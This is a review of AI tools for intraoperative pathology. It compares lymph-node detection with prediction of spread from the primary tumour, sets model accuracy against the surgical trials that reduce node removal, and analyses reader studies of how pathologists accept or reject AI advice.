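Papers on AI and lymph nodes often use similar names for two different tasks. In detection, the model looks for cancer in a slide of lymph node tissue. In prediction, the model uses a slide of the primary tumour, where the cancer began, to estimate whether it has spread to nodes that nobody has examined yet. A pathologist can check a detection by looking at the spot the model marked, but nothing on the tumour slide can confirm a prediction, so the surgeon learns whether it was right only after removing the nodes.

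### Finding cancer in a sentinel node

Pathologists reading frozen sections of sentinel nodes rarely report cancer that isn't there, but they miss a fair number of small deposits. In *Intraoperative Imprint Cytology Versus Frozen Section for Sentinel Lymph Node Assessment*, Mishra, Paswan and colleagues (2026) studied 109 women with breast cancer at a government hospital in eastern India. Permanent sections showed cancer in the sentinel nodes of 61 women. Pathologists had found it on frozen section in 54 of them, a sensitivity of 88.5% (95% confidence interval 78.2% to 94.3%), and had no false positives among the other 48 women, a specificity of 100%. Of the 55 women whose frozen section looked clear, seven, or about one in eight, had cancer in the node.

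Every woman in the study had received chemotherapy before surgery, and all seven missed deposits were small remnants that the treatment had altered, so the result may not hold for women who go straight to surgery. Mishra and colleagues also cite a meta-analysis in which frozen sections had a lower pooled sensitivity of 78%, and specificity was again close to 100%.

They also tested a cheaper method. Before freezing each node, they pressed its cut face onto a glass slide and stained the cells that stuck. These imprints showed cancer in 53 of the 61 positive nodes and took 10 to 12 minutes, compared with 20 to 25 for the frozen section. The agreement between the two methods is somewhat inflated because the same two pathologists read the imprint first and the frozen section soon afterwards. Still, a hospital without a cryostat could get nearly the same answer for the price of a slide and some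 stain, so a node-reading model competes with imprints as well as frozen sections.

Small deposits cause most of the difficulty. In breast cancer, a macrometastasis is larger than 2 mm. A micrometastasis is larger than 0.2 mm (or more than 200 cells) and at most 2 mm, and pathologists call anything smaller isolated tumour cells. Laboratories often cut a node into slices 2 mm thick, because any deposit wider than that must then reach a cut face. A smaller deposit can lie between two faces. If the technician takes one frozen section from each slice, a round deposit 1 mm across has a 50% chance of appearing on a slide, and one 0.5 mm across has a 25% chance.

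If a pathologist recognises 70% of the 0.5 mm deposits that reach a slide, the overall chance of finding one is 17.5%. A model that recognised 95% would raise it to 24%, whereas cutting a second section from the middle of each slice would raise it to 35% with the same pathologist but would use up some tissue.

*Artificial Intelligence-Based Sentinel Lymph Node Metastasis Detection in Cervical Cancer* shows this limit in practice. The software reached 100% sensitivity for micrometastases and macrometastases, but in two cases the micrometastasis appeared only in deeper slices that the laboratory had cut for antibody staining.

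### What CRISP adds, and what it costs

The prospective study of CRISP included 159 patients with sentinel nodes, 49 of whom had cancer in a node. Zhao and colleagues report that CRISP found 40 of the 41 macrometastases and 7 of the 8 micrometastases. Its sensitivity for micrometastases was therefore 87.5%, but with so few cases the 95% confidence interval runs from about 47% to 99.7%, so CRISP might miss half of all micrometastases or almost none. The 87.5% is the model's own sensitivity, not an improvement on what pathologists achieved, although the abstract describes it as enhanced detection through "human-AI collaboration".

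CRISP's high sensitivity came with false alarms. Catching 47 of 49 positive patients is consistent with a cut-off set to catch 95% of them, and at that cut-off CRISP also flagged 16 of the 110 patients whose nodes were clear. Its specificity was 85.5% in these new patients and 85.1% on stored slides. The table applies the results of CRISP and the Indian pathologists to 1,000 patients, 200 of whom have cancer in a sentinel node.

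| Reader | Sensitivity / specificity | Positive patients found | Positive patients missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pathologists in Mishra and colleagues' study | 88.5% / 100% | 177 | 23 | 0 |
| CRISP, 90% cut-off, new patients | 90% / 91.8% | 180 | 20 | 66 |
| CRISP, 95% cut-off, stored slides | 95% / 85.1% | 190 | 10 | 119 |

If the surgeon acted on CRISP alone at the more sensitive cut-off, 309 patients would have a positive result, and 119 of them could have their armpit nodes removed unnecessarily. The comparison is rough because the patients came from different countries and had different treatment. The pathologists' perfect specificity is also based on only 48 women, and at the lower end of its confidence interval, 92.6%, there would be 59 false alarms. Even so, CRISP would add many more false alarms than detections, so a pathologist would have to confirm every positive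 result before the surgeon removed the armpit nodes.

CRISP could be useful if a pathologist checked each node it flagged. The pathologist would probably dismiss most of the false alarms, since pathologists reading these slides unaided rarely report cancer that isn't there. CRISP was correct for 20 of the 23 patients whose original frozen-section report on sentinel nodes was uncertain. Its heatmaps also concentrated on the rim of the node, where lymph enters and the first cancer cells tend to settle.

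CRISP did better with neck nodes from patients having thyroid surgery. At 95% sensitivity, it correctly identified 97 of the 102 patients whose nodes were free of cancer. The unadapted Virchow2 identified all 102, although its specificity on sentinel nodes was only 64.5%. The five-patient gap may be due to chance, but further training on frozen slides evidently doesn't help equally with every kind of node. Papillary thyroid cancer usually forms structures that look nothing like a lymph node, which may make it easy for either model to detect.

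### The Utrecht trial

The best evidence on pathologists using AI to find cancer in nodes comes from permanent sections, which pathologists read without a surgeon waiting. *Clinical implementation of artificial-intelligence-assisted detection of breast cancer metastases* (van Dooijeweert, Flach and colleagues, 2024) reports the CONFIDENT-B trial at University Medical Center Utrecht, which compared 100 sentinel-node specimens read with AI to 90 read without it. The software outlined suspicious areas in yellow, orange or red. If the pathologist saw no cancer on the ordinary slides, the laboratory added antibody stains to look for hidden cancer cells.

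| Deposits present | Found on ordinary slides with AI | Found on ordinary slides without AI | Outlined by the software, both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Macrometastases | 4 of 4 | 12 of 13 | 17 of 17 |
| Micrometastases | 8 of 10 | 7 of 14 | 23 of 24 |
| Isolated tumour cells | 3 of 11 | 0 of 7 | 8 of 18 |

The comparison between 8 of 10 and 7 of 14 is encouraging but weak. The hospital alternated between the two methods every two weeks instead of randomising patients, and the AI group ended up with fewer specimens with metastases and far fewer macrometastases. The trial's main measure was how often pathologists needed antibody stains to find a metastasis. They needed them in 40% of positive cases with AI and 44% without, a difference that could easily be chance. It became statistically significant only after van Dooijeweert and colleagues adjusted for the size of the tumour deposits.

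A comparison on the same slides is more persuasive. When van Dooijeweert and colleagues later ran the software on the slides that pathologists had read unaided, it outlined all 14 micrometastases, including the seven that the pathologists had overlooked. Those seven misses were interpretation errors, which a model can correct.

But the software also outlined a lot of harmless tissue. On an average slide, pathologists had to dismiss about seven yellow outlines, two orange and two red around features such as blood vessels, nerves and immune cells, and a typical specimen had nine slides. In the cervical-cancer study, the pathologist had a median of 128 outlines to review per case. Software like this can be highly sensitive because a pathologist decides which outlines matter. If each outline counted as a diagnosis, the false positives would make that sensitivity useless.

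Pathologists can also overlook cancer that the software has correctly outlined. This happened with one of the two micrometastases that the AI-assisted pathologists missed, which the software had outlined in yellow and orange. The other was in tissue burned by the surgeon's cautery, and the software missed it too. Antibody stains revealed both, but these stains usually aren't done during an operation, so the surgeon would usually have finished without knowing the cancer was there.

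The pathologists read faster with AI, averaging 3 minutes 41 seconds instead of 6 minutes 4 seconds, but this comes from only 27 timed readings, nearly all by one pathologist. UMC Utrecht has since made the software standard in breast cancer. That seems reasonable where pathologists check every negative reading with antibody stains. During surgery they have to read frozen sections quickly, with ice damage and without that check, so the Utrecht figures probably overstate what the same software would achieve there. *AI for pathologists*, a later test of a metastasis detector from the same manufacturer, excluded slides with artefacts, poor staining or an equivocal diagnosis, which are common in frozen-section work.

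The Utrecht results also raise doubt about how well CRISP detects micrometastases. Utrecht's pathologists examined five levels of each block and then added antibody stains, and they found 24 micrometastases and 17 macrometastases. The CRISP study had 8 micrometastases and 41 macrometastases. Its patients may have had more advanced disease. However, if the Guangzhou laboratory searched its permanent sections less thoroughly, it would have counted some patients with small deposits as negative, and CRISP's true sensitivity for micrometastases would be lower than the study suggests.

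### Predicting spread from the primary tumour

A model can learn which features of a tumour tend to occur with cancer in the lymph nodes, such as poorly organised cells or tumour cells in small vessels. But tumours with the same features may have spread in one patient and not in another, so even a model that identified every feature correctly would make mistakes.

Guo and colleagues used PulmoFoundation, their lung model, to predict lymph node metastases from frozen sections of the primary tumour. The model's AUC was 0.761 (95% confidence interval 0.626 to 0.875), which they call moderate. They suggest that the prediction might help when the surgeon can't sample the nodes thoroughly.

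The model did much better on permanent sections from removed tumours, with an AUC of 0.975 at the hospital where it was developed. On new patients at the same hospital, the AUC fell to 0.849. It wrongly predicted spread in 95 of 300 patients with clear nodes and missed it in 8 of 86 with positive nodes. Fewer than half of its positive predictions were correct (78 of 173).

Guo and colleagues looked at which tumours caused the errors, and their breakdown makes the result look worse:

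| Primary tumour, in patients with clear nodes | Patients | Wrongly predicted to have spread |
|---|---|---|
| In situ or minimally invasive adenocarcinoma | 107 | 4 (4%) |
| Invasive adenocarcinoma | 151 | 62 (41%) |
| Squamous cell carcinoma | 28 | 18 (64%) |
| Neuroendocrine tumours | 7 | 5 (71%) |
| Other or unrecorded types | 7 | 6 (86%) |

Very early adenocarcinomas almost never spread to the lymph nodes. Only one patient with such a tumour in the study had a positive node, so a surgeon who knew the tumour type could have predicted clear nodes without a model. Among the other 193 patients with clear nodes, who had invasive cancers, PulmoFoundation wrongly predicted spread in 91 (47%), little better than chance.

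Guo and colleagues attribute these errors to aggressive-looking tumours that had not spread. This explanation is sensible, and it suggests that the model was measuring how dangerous the tumour looked. That may help estimate a patient's prognosis, but it is a poor reason to remove nodes. Negative predictions were more reliable, with 205 of 213 correct, though that share partly reflects the many early tumours in the study. A surgeon who skipped node sampling because of a negative prediction would also leave the patient's stage unknown, which could affect later drug treatment.

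All of these prospective figures come from permanent sections of removed tumours. Guo and colleagues did not include the frozen-section version in their prospective study, although it is the one a surgeon could use during the operation, and it had the lower AUC in the first place. The prediction would be most useful in operations where surgeons now remove nodes on suspicion alone. Papillary thyroid cancer could be one such case, because surgeons disagree about removing neck nodes that look normal. Zhao and colleagues cite a 2023 multicentre study that tried to predict the status of these nodes from frozen sections of the thyroid tumour.

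The name of a task doesn't always show whether a model detected cancer in the lymph node or inferred its spread from the primary tumour. The breast model BRAVE has a frozen-section task called "lymph node metastasis prediction", nearly the same name that Guo and colleagues use for inferring spread from the primary tumour. BRAVE's task is almost certainly detection in the node. Xu and colleagues refer to its slides as "lymph-node cases" when they discuss freezing damage, and they group the task with checking margins, which pathologists do after the main tumour is out. BRAVE's AUC of 0.976 also suggests detection, since it is close to CRISP's 0.984 for detection in stored sentinel nodes and far above the 0.761 for inferring spread from the primary tumour.

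If the task is read as detection, BRAVE's result is good but no better than CRISP's. Xu and colleagues developed the model for this task on 499 cases, 201 of them positive, and its AUC averaged 0.920 at two other hospitals. The 0.976 is not evidence that AI can tell from a breast tumour whether cancer has spread to the armpit nodes.

### Fewer breast patients need an immediate answer

Better detection helps a patient only if the result should change the operation, which is now much less common in breast cancer than it once was. For decades, surgeons removed the remaining armpit nodes whenever the sentinel node contained cancer. Five large randomised trials (Z0011, AMAROS, SENOMAC, SOUND and INSEMA) then tested whether women could safely have less surgery. In the first three, the women had cancer in a sentinel node. In SOUND and INSEMA, the women's nodes appeared normal before surgery, and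 one group in each trial had no armpit surgery.

| Trial | Who took part | Less surgery | More surgery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Z0011 | One or two positive sentinel nodes; breast-conserving surgery and radiotherapy | No dissection: 86.3% alive at 10 years | Dissection: 83.6% |
| AMAROS | Positive sentinel node | Radiotherapy to the armpit: cancer returned there in 1.2% by 5 years | Dissection: 0.4% |
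| SENOMAC | One or two sentinel nodes with macrometastases; mastectomy allowed | No dissection: 89.7% alive without recurrence at 5 years | Dissection: 88.7% |
| SOUND | Tumour up to 2 cm; normal armpit ultrasound | No sentinel-node biopsy: 98.0% free of distant disease at 5 years | Biopsy: 97.7% |
| INSEMA | Tumour up to 5 cm; breast-conserving surgery | No sentinel-node biopsy: 91.9% alive without invasive disease at 5 years | Biopsy: 91.7% |

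The Z0011 trial shows most clearly why finding more cancer need not help. Of the women who had a dissection, 27% had cancer in further nodes. Because the women were randomised, a similar share of the other group probably kept cancerous nodes, yet cancer returned in the nearby nodes of only 1.5% of that group over ten years. Radiotherapy and drugs presumably controlled most of the cancer that the surgeons had left.

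But dissection can cause arm swelling. In AMAROS, 23% of the women who had a dissection showed signs of it five years later, compared with 11% of those who had radiotherapy instead.

Each trial has weaknesses. Surgeons recruited fewer than half of the 1,900 women planned for Z0011, and cancer returned in the armpit so rarely in AMAROS that the researchers could not formally show the two treatments to be equivalent. Most women in SOUND and INSEMA had small, slow-growing tumours, so these two trials provide little evidence about aggressive ones. But the five trials took place in different countries with different rules, and their results agree. SENOMAC also extended the approach to women who had a mastectomy, whom Z0011 had excluded.

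For a woman who meets these criteria, the surgeon doesn't need the node result before closing. The permanent section can still affect her drugs and radiotherapy, but it arrives in time for those decisions. Many women with small tumours and a clear ultrasound may not have a sentinel node removed at all. In 2025, the American Society of Clinical Oncology advised against routine sentinel-node biopsy in postmenopausal women aged 50 or over who are having breast-conserving treatment for a low-risk tumour of up to 2 cm and have a normal armpit ultrasound.

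The extra positive nodes that AI is most likely to find are the ones that matter least. In the example of 1,000 patients, CRISP at the 95% cut-off would find 13 more node-positive patients than the Indian pathologists did, or 34 more than pathologists with the pooled sensitivity of 78%. Most of these extra patients would have small deposits. In an earlier trial, IBCSG 23-01, researchers randomly assigned women with only micrometastases in their sentinel nodes to have a dissection or not, and dissection did not improve disease-free survival.

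Hospitals that follow these trials would therefore gain little from a more sensitive frozen section. Where surgeons still remove the armpit nodes after every positive result, greater sensitivity would lead to more dissections, most of them for deposits that other treatment would have controlled. More patients would end up with swollen arms, even though the hospital's accuracy figures would improve. Women covered by the trials would benefit more from dropping routine frozen sections than from better reading of the slides.

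### Where the result still changes the operation

Mishra and colleagues point out that the Z0011 criteria exclude most patients at large public hospitals in India, where mastectomy is increasingly common and radiotherapy is hard to get. Nearly all the women who avoided dissection in the trials had radiotherapy, so a surgeon can't assume the same result for a patient who may never receive it. An accurate answer during surgery could spare such a patient a second operation that she might be unable to afford or travel for. The trials also offer little guidance for women with three or more positive sentinel nodes.

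Chemotherapy before surgery is another important exception. Cancer that survives in a node after chemotherapy may be resistant to the drugs, so many surgeons still remove the remaining nodes, even for a small deposit. All the women in the Indian study had chemotherapy before surgery, so its 88.5% sensitivity is one of the more relevant figures for judging AI.

Lymph nodes from patients treated before surgery are harder for both software and pathologists to assess. In Utrecht, the average number of harmless red outlines per slide rose from 0.9 in untreated patients to 3.1 in treated patients. Yellow outlines rose from 5.4 to 10.0. Five treated patients had isolated tumour cells, deposits that could matter only because of the earlier treatment, and the software outlined the cells in four of them. A developer could help breast surgeons by collecting frozen nodes from treated women and reporting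 the results for them separately.

In cervical cancer, a positive node can lead to less surgery rather than more. European guidelines advise against removing the womb and surrounding tissue if a node contains cancer. The patient has chemotherapy and radiotherapy instead, because adding surgery increases side effects without a clear benefit. In SENTIX, an international trial, frozen sections missed about half of the positive sentinel nodes. That leaves plenty of room for improvement, though many of the missed deposits were small and may never have been on the frozen slide. After a false positive, a woman could lose the chance of a curative operation.

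*Artificial Intelligence-Based Sentinel Lymph Node Metastasis Detection in Cervical Cancer* reports that software trained on breast and colon cancers also worked on squamous cancers of the cervix. This result is encouraging, but the test was small and used permanent sections, so it is not yet clear whether the software would also work on frozen ones.

In lung surgery, the choice between removing a whole lobe and only part of it can still depend on a frozen section of a lymph node. PulmoFoundation's prediction from the primary tumour would be a poor substitute for that section, though it might lead a surgeon to sample one more node before choosing the smaller operation.

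### Ovary and womb: the primary tumour guides the dissection

When ovarian cancer is suspected, surgeons often use a frozen section of the ovary to decide whether to remove lymph nodes. If the mass is benign, they leave the nodes alone. If it is an invasive cancer that seems confined to the ovary, they may remove nodes from the pelvis and along the aorta to find out whether it has spread. Unlike the prediction task, this only requires the model or pathologist to identify the tumour, and surgeons then follow guidelines on whether to remove nodes.

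Pathologists diagnose ovarian tumours well from frozen sections when the tumour is clearly benign or clearly malignant. In a Cochrane review of frozen sections for suspicious pelvic masses, Ratnavelu and colleagues (2016) found an average sensitivity of 90.0% and specificity of 99.5% for invasive cancer. But when the frozen section suggested a borderline tumour, the final diagnosis was invasive cancer in about one woman in five. The distinction matters because removing the lymph nodes doesn't improve survival in borderline disease. Ovarian tumours can also be very large, so the frozen samples may miss a small invasive area.

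CRISP does not directly address this problem. Zhao and colleagues used it to sort ovarian slides into primary cancer, cancer that had spread from another organ, and benign disease, with no separate class for borderline tumours. Recognising a metastasis from the bowel or stomach is useful because the surgeon would then look for the original tumour instead of staging the ovary. In a second test, CRISP separated serous, clear cell and endometrioid cancers. But if a model has to assign a borderline tumour to one of these classes, any result will mislead the surgeon.

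The case for removing the nodes has also weakened in advanced ovarian cancer. In the LION trial, surgeons removed all visible cancer from 647 women whose nodes looked normal, and also removed the nodes in half of them. Median survival was 65.5 months with node removal and 69.2 months without it. With node removal, 3.1% of women died within 60 days of surgery, compared with 0.9% without it. A frozen-section model could therefore influence node surgery mainly in women whose disease appears to be early-stage, where pathologists most often have trouble diagnosing borderline tumours.

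A biopsy has usually diagnosed cancer of the womb lining before the operation, so the surgeon wants to know how aggressive the tumour is and how far it has grown into the muscle wall. Under rules that Mayo Clinic surgeons developed, a woman can keep her nodes if the frozen section shows a low- or middle-grade tumour of the common type that is no more than 2 cm across and has grown no more than halfway through the wall. A model that only detects cancer doesn't help with this decision. A useful model would have to measure depth, which it could do only if the pathologist had frozen tissue from where the tumour went deepest.

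Two randomised trials found that routinely removing pelvic nodes did not help women with early cancer of the womb lining live longer. Many surgeons now take only the sentinel nodes, whatever the frozen section of the womb shows. They often avoid freezing those nodes too, to save the tissue for a thorough search of the permanent sections. The frozen section of the womb remains useful when the marker dye fails to reach the sentinel node on one side of the pelvis and the surgeon has to decide whether to remove all the nodes on that side.

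## Do pathologists decide better with AI advice?

Two experiments have measured whether pathologists diagnose frozen sections more accurately when they can see an AI model's answer alongside the slide, and in both they did. Both were reader studies, in which pathologists diagnose a fixed set of stored cases with and without AI, so no operation depended on their answers.

### Eight pathologists and 99 doubtful lung cases

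Guo and colleagues tested PulmoFoundation, their lung model, with eight pathologists at Nanfang Hospital. Four had more than five years' experience in chest pathology and four had less. Each diagnosed the same 658 cases twice, with a four-week break between rounds to let them forget the slides. Four pathologists, chosen at random, saw the model's answers in the first round, and the other four saw them in the second. Guo and colleagues randomised the order of reading, not patients' care, though they call the study a randomised controlled trial.

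Only 99 of the cases were frozen sections. The pathologists had to decide whether each was benign or malignant. With AI, they saw the slide and the model's answer, but no probability or heatmap. They had no time limit.

With the model's help, pathologists' accuracy on the frozen sections rose from 76.8% to 88.0%. Their median reading time fell from 104 to 84 seconds, and their mean confidence rose from 8.0 to 8.9 on a ten-point scale. The junior pathologists gained most, going from 64.6% to 80.6% accuracy, while the senior ones went from 88.9% to 95.5%. As a group, the juniors were still less accurate with the model than the seniors were without it. One junior scored 58.6% unaided, and calling every case benign would have scored 53.5%.

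The pathologists also agreed with one another more often. Guo and colleagues measured this with kappa, which discounts the agreement that would occur by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa measures agreement between pathologists, with 0 meaning no more than chance and 1 meaning perfect agreement. On the frozen sections, it rose from 0.37 without AI to 0.62 with it. About half of these cases were benign, so two people guessing at random would agree about half the time. On that assumption, pairs of pathologists agreed on about 69% of cases without AI and 81% with it.

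Pathologists who see the same AI advice can agree more without being correct more often, because they can make the same mistake. *Enhancing Interstitial Lung Disease Diagnoses Through Multimodal AI Integration* describes four general pathologists who classified 69 specimens of scarred or inflamed lung, none of them frozen sections. With AI, their agreement with one another, measured by kappa, rose from 0.273 to 0.737. Their agreement with a panel of experts rose much less, from 0.278–0.53 to 0.474–0.602. This matters for departments that rely on second opinions, because two pathologists who have both seen the model's answer no longer give independent opinions.

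In the first round of the lung study, before anyone had seen a case twice, the pathologists with AI outperformed those without it by a similar margin, so memory of the slides does not explain the improvement. A bigger concern is that six of the paper's authors served as readers. One of them also helped to design the study and analyse the results, although Guo and colleagues report that the readers did not know the study's hypotheses.

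### Why routine work would show a smaller gain

The pathologists who originally handled these 99 frozen sections were unsure of them and hedged their reports, so these cases left a lot of room for improvement. In the audits of routine work, pathologists get about 97% of frozen sections right. AI could therefore add at most about three percentage points there, and sampling errors account for part of that gap.

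Guo and colleagues also sorted all 658 cases by how often the unaided pathologists got them right. With AI advice, accuracy rose from 60.4% to 80.1% in the hardest third but barely changed in the easiest third, going from 99.2% to 99.1%. Some of the gain on the hardest cases would have appeared without AI, because cases chosen for low accuracy on one reading tend to have higher accuracy on another. But the lack of gain on the easy cases matters, because most frozen sections are easy.

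In the prospective study of CRISP, 18% of patients had uncertain reports. If pathologists gained 11.2 points in accuracy on cases like those and nothing on the rest, their overall accuracy would rise by two points, which is still worthwhile but much less than 11.2.

The study also required pathologists to give a definite diagnosis in cases where their colleagues had hedged. Guo and colleagues did not compare AI advice with deferring the diagnosis.

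### The breast study, and one that measured confidence

Xu and colleagues ran a similar study of BRAVE, their breast model, also with eight pathologists and a four-week break. Across biopsies, frozen sections and slides from removed tumours, balanced accuracy (the average of sensitivity and specificity) rose from 88.5% to 95.1%. For the frozen-section part, the researchers drew 100 cases at random from their test sets, balanced between benign and malignant. These cases are closer to ordinary ones than the lung cases were.

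| Frozen-section results | PulmoFoundation, lung | BRAVE, breast |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | 99, all originally doubtful | 100, drawn at random |
| What pathologists saw | Label | Label, probability and heatmap |
| Time limit | None | 10 minutes |
| All eight pathologists | 76.8% to 88.0% | 90.0% to 95.9% |
| Four juniors | 64.6% to 80.6% | 84.2% to 94.3% |
| Four seniors | 88.9% to 95.5% | 95.9% to 97.6% |
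| Model alone | 98.0% | 95.5% |
| Kappa | 0.37 to 0.62 | 0.59 to 0.84 |
| Adjusted reading time | 15% shorter | 19% shorter |

(The lung figures are plain accuracy and the breast figures balanced accuracy, which are nearly the same thing when about half the cases are malignant.)

The senior pathologists in the breast study gained less than two points. That is probably the best available estimate of how much AI advice would help an experienced pathologist, though it comes from only four people.

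With BRAVE's help, pathologists corrected errors in 8.7% of the frozen-section readings and made new ones in 2.1%, or roughly one new error for every four corrected. These shares don't quite match the rise in balanced accuracy, so they are best treated as approximate. Most of the corrections, 7.4% of all readings, apparently involved benign tissue that the unaided pathologists had called malignant. If so, they had made this error in about 15% of the benign cases, compared with 1 of 146 at the Indian cancer centre. The study did not let pathologists cut deeper sections or defer the diagnosis, so many of the errors that the AI helped correct would probably never have reached a surgeon in a real operation.

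In the lung study, AI advice saved 20 seconds per case, but the model's answer was ready in advance. In a working laboratory, scanning the slide and running the model takes two to three minutes, so a pathologist who waited for the answer would finish later than one who did not.

A third study, *An end-to-end multifunctional AI platform for intraoperative diagnosis*, prospectively tested pathologists and AI together on frozen sections. It reports that GAS, the image-redrawing system, significantly increased the pathologists' confidence. Confident pathologists are less likely to defer a diagnosis, but a cleaner image can increase confidence without adding any information about the tissue.

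### Wrong advice accepted, right advice rejected

PulmoFoundation was wrong in 15 of the 658 cases. Eight pathologists read each case with AI assistance, so they saw a wrong answer in 120 of 5,264 readings. They made the right final diagnosis in only 26 of those 120 readings, and in 93 they made the same wrong diagnosis as the model.

These 93 errors suggest less automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's advice when it is wrong, than they first appear to. In 81 of them, the same pathologist had also been wrong without AI, so the advice may have reinforced the error but did not create it. In the other 12, the pathologist had been right without AI.

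Guo and colleagues report these 12 as 0.2% of all AI-assisted readings, which makes the problem look negligible. Most of those readings could not have misled anyone, because the displayed answer was correct. Their supplementary counts allow a more useful breakdown:

| Pathologist without AI | Model's answer | Readings, all tasks | Right with AI | Readings, frozen sections | Right with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
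| Right | Right | 4,347 | 4,327 | 605 | 597 |
| Wrong | Right | 797 | 473 | 171 | 96 |
| Right | Wrong | 34 | 22 | 3 | 3 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 86 | 4 | 13 | 1 |

In only 34 readings was the pathologist initially right and the model wrong, and the pathologist ended up wrong in 12 of them (35%). When the model was right, pathologists changed a correct answer to a wrong one in 20 of 4,347 readings. The 35% is a rough figure because it comes from at most 15 cases, and pathologists may waver on such cases even without advice. It is still a better measure than 0.2% of how easily wrong advice misleads pathologists.

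For frozen sections, the corresponding figure is 0 out of 3. No pathologist gave up a correct diagnosis because of wrong advice, but there were only three occasions when this could have happened.

Pathologists made most of the remaining errors even though they could see the model's correct answer. This was true of 344 of their 438 final errors, and of 83 of the 95 errors on frozen sections. The model was right in 97.7% of readings, while the pathologists who could see its answer were right in 91.7%. When pathologists had misdiagnosed a frozen section on their own and the model was right, they reached the correct diagnosis with its advice only 56% of the time.

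The pathologists saw only a label, with no probability and no indication of where on the slide to look, and they knew little about how Guo and colleagues had built the model. A careful doctor should hesitate to change a cancer diagnosis on that basis. But their review caught few of the model's errors and rejected many of its correct answers, which is evidence against assuming that a pathologist's review will remove the errors and leave the correct answers alone.

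### Would the model have done better alone?

PulmoFoundation made two errors on these 99 frozen sections, while the eight pathologists it was advising averaged about 12 each. Only one of them, a senior pathologist who scored 99.0%, was more accurate with the model's advice than the model was alone.

There are good reasons not to expect the same result with new patients. Guo and colleagues held back a fifth of a set of 494 doubtful Nanfang cases for testing, and the 99 cases match that fifth in number and in their mix of benign and malignant. If they are the same cases, the model was not trained on them, but it was trained on about 350 others from the same laboratory with the same kind of hedged report.

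The results on those held-back cases are also suspiciously good. PulmoFoundation and four general-purpose models each had an AUC of at least 0.999 on slides that had left pathologists unsure. PulmoFoundation's AUC was lower, at 0.970, on 271 new frozen-section patients at the same hospital, even though most of them should have been easier to diagnose. One possible explanation, which the published results can't confirm or rule out, is that the benign and malignant slides in the older set differed in some way unrelated to cancer, such as when the laboratory prepared or scanned them, and that all five models relied on that difference.

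With an ordinary cut-off of 0.5, PulmoFoundation was right for 252 of the 271 new patients, or 93%. CRISP was right for 84.6% of new patients with uncertain reports. Both figures are more realistic guides to the accuracy of advice during surgery than the 98% in the reader study. The pathologists in that study also worked from the slides alone. The reader study therefore shows that they made poor use of a very accurate model, but not that the model would be as accurate in live work or would outperform a pathologist.

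### How accurate does the advice have to be?

The lung study's figures can give a rough idea of when advice does more harm than good. Let p be the pathologist's accuracy alone and m the model's. Suppose that pathologists accept 56% of the corrections they need, as they did on frozen sections, and give up a correct answer 35% of the time when the model is wrong, as they did across all tasks. If the two make their errors independently, the change in accuracy is:

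change = 0.56 × (1 − p) × m − 0.35 × p × (1 − m)

The table applies this to 1,000 cases and a model that is right 93% of the time.

| Pathologist's accuracy alone | Errors corrected | Correct answers lost | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 77% | 120 | 19 | +101 |
| 90% | 52 | 22 | +30 |
| 97% | 16 | 24 | −8 |

The model's advice greatly helps a struggling pathologist but slightly harms an excellent one. The model would have to be right in about 95% of cases to avoid lowering the accuracy of a pathologist who is right 97% of the time.

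The real loss would probably be smaller than this, because pathologists are surely harder to mislead on obvious cases than on the borderline ones that produced the 35% figure. Pathologists and models also tend to fail on the same slides, so the model would correct fewer of the pathologists' errors and mislead them less often. But these two factors are unlikely to reverse the direction of the effect. A hospital with expert pathologists needs a more accurate model than a hospital without them, and it can't assume its experts will gain as much as juniors did on doubtful cases.

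### Working against the clock

Reader studies usually take place in calm conditions, but pathologists read frozen sections while a surgeon waits. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) tested how time pressure affects pathologists' use of AI. They asked 28 trained pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images of stained tissue, first alone and then, two weeks later, with an AI model's estimate. Half of the images in each session had a time limit. The experiment did not involve frozen sections.

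The experts did better overall with AI. But Rosbach and colleagues found an automation bias rate of about 7%, based on how often experts changed a correct estimate to a wrong one after inaccurate advice. Time pressure did not make these errors more frequent, but it made them larger because the experts moved further towards the model's estimate.

Researchers often express that movement as the weight of advice:

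weight = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

If a pathologist first says 40%, the model says 60% and the pathologist settles on 50%, the weight given to the advice is 0.5. In a related statistical analysis, Rosbach and colleagues found that the model's number influenced the final answer almost as much as the expert's own first estimate, and that its influence grew under time pressure. They treat this influence as a bias, but averaging your estimate with that of an independent adviser who is about as accurate as you are usually improves it. The harm comes from giving bad advice the same weight as good advice. Frozen-section diagnosis also leaves less room for compromise, because the surgeon must either remove a lymph-node group or leave it in place.

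More experienced experts relied less on the model, as did those who had been more confident when working alone. But experts who felt more confident while using AI relied on it more. This is another reason to be wary of studies that measure success by confidence, such as the GAS study.

Everyone in the experiment worked alone first and with AI second, so practice may account for some of the improvement. Some studies outside pathology found that people depend more on automation when they are short of time, and others found that they depend on it less, according to *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology* (2024), an earlier report of the same experiment.

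Neither frozen-section reader study settles the question. Xu and colleagues gave pathologists ten minutes per frozen section, but readings across their three tasks averaged less than three minutes and nobody ran out of time, so the limit probably put little pressure on them.

### Before or after the pathologist's own reading?

In both reader studies on frozen sections, the model's answer accompanied the slide, so pathologists could see it before forming an opinion. *Artificial intelligence-based real-time histopathology of gastric cancer using confocal laser endomicroscopy* describes a test in which four pathologists judged 100 images before seeing the AI's answers, then revised their diagnoses. The images were of fresh stomach tissue instead of frozen sections. The pathologists' accuracy rose from 74% to 97%, from 63% to 85%, from 65% to 76% and from 78% to 79%. The model had been 99% accurate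 on a separate set of images, so the pathologist who gained only one percentage point had probably rejected many correct answers from the AI.

None of these studies compared the two orders directly, and the better choice isn't obvious. Reading the slide before seeing the model's answer protects the pathologist from being anchored by it. But people may defend a diagnosis once they've committed to it, and in the lung study, rejecting good advice caused far more errors than accepting bad advice.

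Reading the slide before seeing the model's answer takes little extra time during surgery if the laboratory scans the slide straight after the pathologist examines it, or cuts a second slice for the scanner. The pathologist can then start as soon as the technician has stained the slide, and the laboratory can act on any disagreement with the model. On the 99 lung cases, the pathologists' unaided answers differed from the model's in 174 of 792 readings, and the model was right in 171 of those. Asking a colleague or cutting deeper into the tissue whenever the two disagreed would have drawn attention to 171 of the 184 unaided errors. A less accurate model would raise more false alarms, but these do much less damage if they lead to a second look than if they change the diagnosis.

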